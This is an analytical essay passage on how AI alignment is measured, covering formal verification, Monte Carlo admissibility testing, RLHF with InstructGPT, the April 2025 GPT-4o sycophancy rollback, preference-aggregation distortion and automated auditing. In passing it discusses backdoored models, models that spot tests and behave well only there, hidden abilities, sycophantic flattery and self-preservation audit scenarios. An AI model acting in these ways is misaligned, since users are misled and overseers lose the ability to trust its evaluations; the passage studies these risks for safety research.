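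In the formal definition, the world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Where the designers know the odds, the set contains a single distribution. Where they don't, as with how a particular person will react, they can put in every behaviour they consider possible and require the proof to hold for all of them. The specification $\psi$ gives each policy $\pi$ a number between 0 and 1, such as the lowest probability, across everything the model allows, that the policy never breaks a certain rule. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and people decide which values are acceptable. A certificate might then assert that

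$$\psi(\pi,m)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

This means that if the world behaves in one of the ways $m$ allows, the chance of breaking the rule is at most $\epsilon$. The certificate doesn't show that $m$ is accurate or that people would be happy with a world in which the rule holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the two ends of each scale and one level in between.

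| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to express | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
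| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A program that hunts for inputs that make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even if finding the proof took an enormous amount of work. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to write such proofs while keeping those systems away from everything except mathematics and computer science.

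The AI can propose one plan at a time, and the verifier blocks any plan without a proof that it meets the specification. Because the verifier doesn't have to prove anything about the AI as a whole, the AI can be as hard to understand as today's chatbots.

### Why its authors don't rely on testing

Testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. Test runs without failures put an upper bound on the failure rate only under similar conditions, and conditions change. For example, human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

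Testing gets harder as systems become more capable. A very capable system might recognise a test and behave well only there, and its own actions may create situations that no tester thought of. An adversary may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade as engineers came to understand bridges in theory. The comparison supports theory more than it supports proof, since bridge engineers also test materials and add safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues also want low-effort tests alongside ambitious proofs, because nobody knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

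In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy looks for a theory of learning agents that defines alignment precisely and lets people prove that a certain kind of agent is aligned. She wants such a theory because, like Carlsmith, she worries that results from safe experiments may not hold in dangerous conditions. Researchers need grounds to expect that a result will carry over to a much more capable system, and she thinks a theory should provide them, with experiments to test its assumptions.

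The guarantees she looks for are often bounds on regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best available policy:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J^*(\pi') - J^*(\pi)$$

Here $J^*$ is the expected value of the results, judged by the user's own preferences, which the agent has to learn. Low regret rules out both badly misunderstanding the user and serving her incompetently, so there is no need to separate the two. But an agent that learns by trial and error may make an irreversible mistake, and any bound on regret needs an assumption that rules this out. In one of Kosoy's models, the agent hands control to a human adviser when it is unsure, and the proof assumes that the adviser avoids such mistakes.

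Theory has so far predicted little about modern neural networks, which is a reason to doubt that it will soon do better. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so in principle people can analyse them exactly. In practice, they have up to trillions of parameters and learn from messy data, and researchers find most regularities by experiment. These regularities usually hold only in closely related settings, which supports Kosoy's worry about extrapolating from experiments.

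### What undecidability does and doesn't exclude

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that someone has already written a "judge", a program that correctly labels any pair of input and output "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

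Suppose a verifier could decide, for any AI, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. A programmer could then build an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code. This AI produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned", and only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible AI. It allows a verifier that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know", and a cautious developer can refuse to run any system that gets this result. It also allows developers to design systems to be provable. If they start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of systems with that property. Melo and colleagues recommend this approach and stress that the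 theorem is about *arbitrary* systems.

They also propose a filter in which the judge examines each output and the system returns a harmless default if the judge objects. No one then needs to prove anything about the network that produced the output, provided the network always finishes. The filter is close to the gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, and it depends entirely on the judge. Even a good judge may be too slow to use. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and others, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and found settings where filtering the outputs is also intractable.

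Agents are harder to verify because they work in loops. A language model that produces one reply of limited length always stops, but a program that keeps calling it until a task is done may never stop. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, suggests a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes the agent's alignment decidable, but the agent may still be misaligned. Deciding may also take far too long, since checking every 300-bit input would mean checking $2^{300}$ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

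Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that stopping isn't enough. He accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system. But an AI that rewrites itself becomes a different system, and he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor good enough for the job would itself need checking.

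Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general. This conclusion seems too strong. Suppose an AI can rewrite any part of itself except the filter on its outputs, and no rewrite can bypass that filter. Its behaviour can keep changing while the property that the filter enforces provably survives. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that this AI has given up some of its freedom to change itself. He describes several such methods of containment as sacrifices, but this one may be worth making for people who want a safe system.

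### Neural networks are hard to check even when they are small

For an ordinary neural network of fixed size, the obstacle to verification is computing time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast in the worst case as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

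These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), nodes that pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once each node's state is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but $n$ nodes have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, delays fixing a node's state for as long as possible, and in practice it never has to do so for many nodes.

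They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 nodes. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do if it is close and on a collision course. Each proof covers infinitely many situations, which test flights could never do.

Even simple networks can be hard to verify. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows this for networks with a single layer and simple specifications, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows it for networks that use only ReLUs. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to check. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes Reluplex as exponential in the worst case but promising in practice. A developer can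 also train several networks and keep one that she manages to verify, though she can't count on success before she starts.

Progress since then has been modest compared with the size of the systems that worry people. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which presents a framework for verifying the convolutional networks common in image recognition, still cites the aircraft networks as the sign of Reluplex's potential for real-world use. Großmann cites another 2026 result, that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, a far harder class of problem than NP. None of these works certifies a general-purpose chatbot or agent in open use. Much of what researchers proved about alignment in 2025 and 2026 is that certain properties cannot be verified in general.

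*The Alignment Trap* (2025) shows that someone can construct a policy with a cryptographic backdoor that survives any efficient alignment method that preserves the policy's capabilities. Checking whether the resulting policy is safe remains cryptographically hard, which is a serious problem for anyone who receives a model from a stranger. The paper doesn't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, or that people can't verify a system they have designed to be verifiable.

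### A valid proof and unpaid wages

Suppose these computational difficulties are gone, and the furniture maker can have a proof of anything that is true. She wants her payments assistant never to overdraw the account. Her specification is that the balance $B_t$ is not negative at the end of any day $t$. In her world model, she assumes that customers pay in some amount $i_t \ge 0$ each day and that only the assistant takes money out.

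The assistant pays each invoice as soon as the balance covers it, and otherwise waits. Its total payments $p_t$ on any day are therefore at most $B_{t-1} + i_t$, so

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + i_t - p_t \ \ge\ 0$$

The account starts with a positive balance, so it can never be overdrawn. The proof is correct and covers every possible sequence of invoices.

On the 24th, the account holds €20,000, and an invoice arrives for €18,000 of timber, due in three weeks. The assistant pays it at once. The next day customers pay in €1,000, and wages of €15,000 fall due. The account now holds only €3,000, so the assistant waits, and the staff go home unpaid. Everything in the world model was true and the balance never fell below zero, but no owner would want this result. The owner had left wages out of the specification. The assistant followed a fixed rule and had no score to raise, so this wasn't reward hacking.

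She adds a requirement that the account must cover the wages on the 25th. To prove that it will, she needs a stronger assumption about income. Her records suggest that customers pay in at least €1,000 every working day, so she assumes this. The assistant now pays other invoices only if the remaining balance, plus €1,000 for each working day left until payday, comes to at least €15,000. It is again easy to prove that the assistant meets the specification. The next month, with five working days left, the assistant lets the balance fall to €10,000. Then her largest customer goes bankrupt, nothing comes in all week, and the wages are late again. The specification was right this time, but the world model's assumption about income was wrong.

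A broader specification might have caught the first error. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition of harm, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below some normal level and a different action would have led to a better one. By this definition, paying for the timber early harmed the staff, who would normally have been paid on time and could have been if the timber payment had waited. But the proof can only use the definition if someone has included the staff in the world model, stated how good or bad each outcome is for them and decided what counts as normal.

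### Can a world model be good enough?

Großmann objects that such guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection and offered several replies.

The guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the proof covers $n$ steps, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound falls as $n$ grows. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, it is 99.9 percent for a thousand steps but only about 37 percent for a million, which an agent that acts once a second would reach in under twelve days. The proposal therefore also allows guarantees for a limited period, after which the system needs a new proof or shuts down.

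Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent this, because such plans require good prediction. This seems right for an AI that takes over by careful planning. But the AI's knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can read, and it may be impossible to turn that knowledge into a model that experts can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. AI systems can also do harm without understanding much. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were badly mistaken about the test they were taking.

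Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. The owner's assumption about customers was wrong, but because she had written it down, a program could monitor it. After the first day without income, the program could have alerted her that the guarantee no longer held, leaving her four working days to arrange a loan. For a system that can't simply stop, such as a moving car, Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that brings it to a safe state. Monitoring and backups don't help if the first sign of error is the catastrophe itself.

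Their answer about specifications is similar. They concede that "harm" is vague and that simple stand-ins for it may fail under strong optimisation, but point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. They also expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidates differ. AI could have shown the owner a month in which "never overdrawn" held and nobody got paid, and she would have seen the mistake at once. This works for omissions that a person recognises when she sees them, but helps less where people disagree about the right result.

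The case for proof is strongest where the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Refusing a fixed list of sequences requires hardly any world model, but refusing every dangerous sequence requires a model of how molecules cause disease. They note that even a perfect model of physics can't provide this without facts about human cells.

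### Admissibility Alignment: estimating the chance of a violation

Where a proof is out of reach, people can still simulate what a system would do. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes to judge a policy by the whole range of outcomes it produces across many simulated futures. A scenario generator $G$ draws possible worlds, including rare and unfavourable ones. The evaluator runs the policy in $N$ of them and counts how often it violates a constraint:

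$$\hat p_{\text{viol}} = \frac{\text{number of runs that violate the constraint}}{N}$$

The evaluator also calculates the average loss in the worst few percent of runs. A policy is admissible only if both numbers are below limits an institution has set in advance, and the institution compares average performance only among admissible policies. The same test can determine which actions a deployed system may take, without changing the underlying model. The method combines formal and outcome-based criteria by applying mathematical limits to evidence about results.

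Duffey's example compares two policies over 20 steps. In normal conditions, the aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step and the cautious one earns 1.0. At each step, there is a 2 percent chance that conditions turn bad permanently, after which both policies lose 2 per step and the aggressive one also loses an extra 10 once. A run violates the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. Over 200,000 runs of each policy, the average totals were almost the same, at 8.75 for the aggressive policy and 8.87 for the cautious one, but the aggressive policy violated the constraint in 7.8 percent of runs and the cautious one in 2.0 percent.

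The cautious policy has a slightly better average, so the example doesn't quite show that averages mislead. But if the aggressive policy earned 1.21 per normal step instead of 1.2, it would have the better average and still violate the constraint nearly four times as often.

The cautious policy violates the constraint only if conditions turn bad at the first step, and the aggressive policy only if they turn bad within the first four steps. It is therefore easy to calculate, without simulation, what happens if the 2 percent figure is wrong.

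| Chance per step that conditions turn bad | Violations, cautious policy | Violations, aggressive policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 2% (Duffey's assumption) | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 4% | 4.0% | 15.1% |

With a limit of 5 percent, the aggressive policy is admissible only in the first of the three rows. Duffey reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.7 to 7.9 percent for the policy's violation rate, but this accounts only for random variation in the simulation. Halving or doubling the assumed chance moves the rate far outside that interval, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal an error in the assumption.

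Duffey acknowledges that every result depends on the scenario generator, on how the simulation represents people and tools, and on the weights given to different values and the limits for risk, which he calls institutional decisions rather than objective truths. The programs that detect violations can also be wrong. He suggests treating the results of a poorly calibrated simulator as bounds under stated assumptions. The word "bounds" is misleading if readers take it to mean limits on the real risk, because the real chance of a violation could be higher or lower than the estimate.

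The furniture maker would run into the same two problems as before. If none of her simulated months included a bankrupt customer, the estimated risk to the wages would be zero. And if she forgot to count unpaid wages as a violation, no number of simulations would reveal the omission. But Duffey's method lets her roughly estimate the odds of a bankruptcy instead of having to assume that one can't happen, and it can run on systems far too complicated for a proof.

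It also evaluates policies only by their external behaviour. Christiano's weak plotter would be admissible if none of the simulated worlds gave it a good opportunity, or if it could tell that they were simulations.

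## User approval as the measure: InstructGPT and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Proofs and simulations need somebody to write down beforehand what people want. Chatbot developers have mostly avoided this by using RLHF, which relies on people's approval. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have specified, so their approval is a convenient measure of alignment. But it is still a proxy, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that users had seemed to like in tests.

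### What InstructGPT counted as aligned

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made user approval a popular measure of alignment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Such a model often adds to the text of an instruction instead of carrying it out. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. The researchers called outputs like this, along with untruthful and toxic ones, "not aligned" with the user.

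Paul Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and its stated aim was close to his definition of alignment. The model should act in accordance with the user's intentions, including unspoken ones such as not being misled. But the team could measure only the outputs. The contractors who judged the answers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user intended. Nobody could compare the model's statements with its beliefs, so the team measured truthfulness instead of honesty. The team also stopped asking whether an answer was potentially harmful, because that depends on how someone later uses it. A toxic paragraph does harm in a customer chat but may be useful for training a filter. The team asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

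About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The team used these rankings for RLHF, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy, which was the model from the imitation stage.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a specially written prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful,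 but not without that instruction, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias.

The team had contractors put helpfulness to the user first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". This makes the preference results somewhat more convincing, because a model that had only learned to exploit the training standard should have done worse under the evaluation standard.

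Even so, some of the answers reflect what the contractors had rewarded. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then attributed theories about the benefits to "some experts". When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model had probably learned to reward answers that sounded humble.

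### Whose approval?

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of particular people. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so many labels depended on who got the task. The researchers also influenced the results by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whose interests can differ from those of their users. For example, a customer may want a chatbot that keeps people on a website as long as possible.

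A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model had therefore learned more than the tastes of 40 individuals, but the second group came from the same two suppliers, so the test is weak evidence about the wider public. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody can train a system that is aligned to everyone's preferences at once. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* therefore proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. At most, an approval rate measures whether the system is aligned enough for the people who gave the ratings.

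### The update that users seemed to like

ChatGPT's users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had used these ratings as an additional reward when training the update. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it gave answers that people wanted to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

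The second post describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the use of the clicks, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It singled out the clicks because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the posts don't include an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

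The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on the standard automated tests generally looked good, and it seemed popular with the small number of users who tried it, compared with people who still had the old model. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by hand before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test scores and user reactions, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

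Flattery was the milder part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Suppose a woman quarrels with her manager and tells ChatGPT she will resign tonight. She may well click thumbs-up on an answer that calls her brave and thumbs-down on one that suggests waiting until morning. Her click records how she feels about the answer that evening, and nobody asks her again three months later. The furniture maker's ratings had the same fault, since she rated each day's payments before the suppliers could complain. Clicks are also a poor way to catch models that oversell their work, because most users rate the work before checking it.

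A defender of approval could point out that users exposed the problem when many of them complained within days, and that OpenAI responded. Their considered opinion after a few days of use was better evidence than their clicks, so developers could collect more of those opinions. This would help with flattery that people come to notice and dislike, but it would help less with a person who enjoys being told that she is right, acts on it and never connects the result with the advice.

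OpenAI promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to block a release over them even when user comparisons look good. This means relying on people who can say that something is wrong before they can measure it. Their judgements are harder to check than a score, and a company under pressure to release a model can overrule them more easily.

### When everyone judges correctly

Approval can also mislead when nobody is flattered and everyone knows exactly how much each answer is worth to them. Suppose 100 people choose between answers A and B, and each person values both answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

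| | Value of A | Value of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.5 | 0.45 | A |
| 40 people | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average or result | 0.30 | 0.67 | A wins, 60 to 40 |

A wins the vote, but B's average value is more than twice A's. Choosing B would lower the value for each of the 60 people by only 0.05 and raise it for each of the other 40 from the bottom of the scale to the top. The vote records which answer each person prefers, but not how strongly. Someone who thinks that one person's 0.5 can't be compared with another's would reject the averages and might be content with the vote. But developers who talk about the average user's satisfaction have already accepted such comparisons.

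Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much value training methods can lose in this way. They define a method's distortion as the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup\ \frac{\max_{\pi'} U(\pi')}{U(\pi)}$$

Here $U$ is the average value across all users, and the worst case covers every possible population. The method can use unlimited data, so a distortion above 1 is a loss that more comparisons of the same kind would not fix. In the vote above, the ratio is 0.67 to 0.30, or about 2.2.

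Their model of how people choose is more realistic than a strict vote. People sometimes pick the answer they value less, and they do so more often when the two are close. A person who values the answers at $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ prefers $x$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose. If someone picks the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

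The inconsistency is useful because people who waver between two answers reveal that the difference matters little to them. With $\beta$ at 4.6, the 60 people each pick A only 56 percent of the time, because they hardly care, while the other 40 each pick B 99 percent of the time. A gets only 34 percent of all choices, so B wins. A would win only if $\beta$ were above about 32, and people would then almost never choose the worst answer over the best.

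But comparisons understate strong preferences relative to weak ones, because a person who already picks her favourite 99 percent of the time has almost no room to show a stronger preference. Suppose there are many possible answers and $\beta$ is again 4.6. About 19 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks the special answer and the second picks it 39 percent of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Every other answer also wins half. The data show no overall preference for any answer, although the special answer is worth 0.19 on average and the others only 0.08.

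If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can find the special answer, however many people take part. Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible answers, every such method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6. If each person makes several comparisons, a more elaborate method might recognise the enthusiasts from their pattern of choices. The bound still applies to methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other one, and this includes the usual methods.

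### RLHF and an alternative

One method does exactly as well as the bound allows. Nash learning from human feedback does without a reward model. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within a permitted distance of the reference policy, including the one with the highest average value, $\pi^*$. Gölz and colleagues show that when one policy meets another, its win rate exceeds one half by at most $\beta$ times $L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi^*)$. Here $L=\tfrac14$ is the choice curve's slope at its steepest point, in the middle, and $\ell$ is the average slope between the middle and the far end, where the difference in value is as large as possible. The Nash policy's win rate against $\pi^*$ is at least one half, so

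$$0 \le L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi^*), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi)} \le \frac{L}{\ell}$$

The ratio $L/\ell$ is the same expression as the lower bound. If the choice curve were a straight line, the two slopes would be equal and nothing would be lost.

RLHF does worse because it fits a single reward to everybody's choices, as if they all came from one "mythical user". If nothing keeps the policy near the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, and that square is about 5.5 when $\beta$ is 4.6. In practice, developers limit the distance between the two policies, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. The following example uses the construction in the paper's proof, with numbers chosen for $\beta = 4.6$.

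| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 95 percent of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 5 percent of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose c appears in the comparisons about 100 times as often as a or b, but the reference policy almost never produces c, and the limit on distance from that policy prevents training from making c common. Training can then only shift the policy toward a or b. Both usually lose to c, but b wins 5.9 percent of those comparisons and a only 5.0 percent, because the few people who like b like it so much. Nearly all the data about a and b come from comparisons with c, so the reward model scores b higher. RLHF therefore moves the policy to b, which is worth a quarter as much as a. People who compared a and b directly would have chosen a about 70 percent of the time, but the data included too few such comparisons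 to change which one scored higher.

This result depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tends to give. The mismatch was much smaller for InstructGPT, since most of the answers compared came from the model that also served as the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared answers exactly match what the model tends to give. Their exponential result is mainly a warning against training a model on preferences about answers quite different from its own.

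Some public leaderboards have the same weakness as RLHF. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each model. The same mathematics implies that the top model could be several times less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The bounds apply to the worst possible populations of users, and Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst-case guarantee.

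Better aggregation wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o episode. Using distortion to compare policies means judging them by the same values that govern people's choices, and so assuming that people pick what is good for them, apart from some noise. If most users prefer flattery in the moment, Nash learning will produce a policy that flatters them.

### Does a more capable model count as better aligned?

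Approval and other outcome-based measures also rise when a model just becomes more capable, as when the furniture maker's assistant gets better at reading the post. Whether this counts as progress on alignment depends on which of Jha and colleagues' three ideals is meant. The ideals can conflict, as in their example of a model that produces fewer hallucinations, or invented facts.

| Ideal | A system is misaligned if ... | A model that invents fewer facts |
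|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible | better aligned |
| Social judiciousness | its outputs, where people use them, create or worsen harmful social trends | better aligned, if less misinformation spreads |
| Takeover avoidance | it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world | perhaps more dangerous, if it is more capable and its aims are no better |

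Jha and colleagues place InstructGPT under task reliability, which defines alignment as competence at what people want. Under that definition, it is no objection that a measure counts capability as alignment. The objection matters to people who worry about takeover, because they fear highly competent AI systems that pursue the wrong ends. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes may also be better at recognising a test or deceiving its overseers.

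Efforts to reduce sycophancy can create the same conflict. Jha and colleagues note that a model needs a better grasp of the facts to contradict a user who is wrong, and that this knowledge may make it more aware of its own situation. Some people would also object to a company's model overriding users' beliefs, because it concentrates power in the company. A model that never disagrees with users avoids that objection but leaves their misconceptions uncorrected.

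They say that nobody has published a positive argument that such conflicts are rare. But they don't show that the conflicts are common either, and they list as an open question how often reducing hallucination also increases the abilities a scheming model would need. The answer probably depends on the method. Teaching a model more facts makes it more capable, but teaching it to say "I don't know" adds little that would help it deceive anyone. Both methods could lead to the same score on a test that counts false statements.

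Capability and truthfulness also don't always rise together. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length, invented facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of questions about people.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on general ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then calculated how closely scores on various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. When a benchmark follows capability this closely, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research produced the rise. The gains can still be valuable, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for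 its users whatever the cause.

The objection is weaker against InstructGPT than against comparisons between generations of models. InstructGPT and GPT-3 were trained on the same web text, and the reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. The fall in invented facts from 41 to 21 percent was on tasks where the user supplied the text, so GPT-3's input already contained the necessary information. And the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters surely didn't contain more knowledge than a GPT-3 model over a hundred times its size.

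### Counting only avoidable failures

A measure can try to leave capability out by counting only cases in which a model does worse than it could. Under one proposal, an output is misaligned if the user would have preferred a different one, the model could have produced it, and the model could tell that the user wanted it in that situation. An error the model couldn't have avoided counts as a lack of ability.

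An evaluator can show that a model could have done better by rewording the prompt without adding anything that would help a person do the task. She can also train the model on a few examples, too few to teach it a new skill, or find another task that the model can do only if it has the ability in question. If any of these works, the model already had the ability. GPT-3 clearly could have done better. Two OpenAI researchers spent an hour each looking for a prompt that would make it follow instructions, and the best one cut InstructGPT's odds of being preferred from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. Much of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from abilities GPT-3 already had.

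For the furniture maker, this measure separates the two kinds of failure that her results had combined. The five false reports count, because the assistant's own log showed that it had not done the check. The seven double payments count only if the assistant can recognise a duplicate invoice when asked in another context. Better reading alone would not improve its score and could worsen it, because an assistant that has learned to recognise duplicates and still pays them is failing at something it can do.

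The GPT-4o update also fails by this measure, provided that users would have preferred an answer without the flattery. The model could have given one, since the previous version was less sycophantic and further training had not removed its ability to disagree. But the users in OpenAI's comparison seemed to prefer the new version. The measure controls for capability but doesn't settle what people want. An evaluator still has to decide whether to go by what a user clicks, what she would say a month later or what the developer's written policy requires. The proposal combines the developer's rules with the user's aim in doing the task, which would probably rule out most of the flattery, but someone still has to interpret both.

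Inability is also much harder to prove than ability. When no prompt brings out a better answer, the model may be unable to give one, or the evaluators may not have found the right prompt. A model that deliberately hides an ability would look the same, and evaluators would mistake its failures for inability. Evaluators can handle ordinary uncertainty by reporting a range for the number of avoidable failures, counting doubtful cases as unavoidable for the lower limit and as avoidable for the upper. Better instructions for the people who label the cases may then narrow the range. But once models can do work that those people can't judge, nobody will reliably notice that a better answer was possible.

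## Audit scores and experience in use: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Users often miss the model failures that worry alignment researchers most, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for them with automated auditing, in which one AI model stages difficult situations for another. In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that, by this measure, models had become much better aligned in half a year. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed that kind of optimism in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He based his case mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5, the best Claude model in Leike's comparison, and its successor, Opus 4.6.

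### Auditor, target and judge

An audit starts from a short instruction describing a situation in which a model might behave badly. For example, the model might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, or face a shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. An AI model called the auditor acts out the situation with the model being assessed, called the target. The auditor writes messages that seem to come from a user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception, sycophancy and self-preservation.

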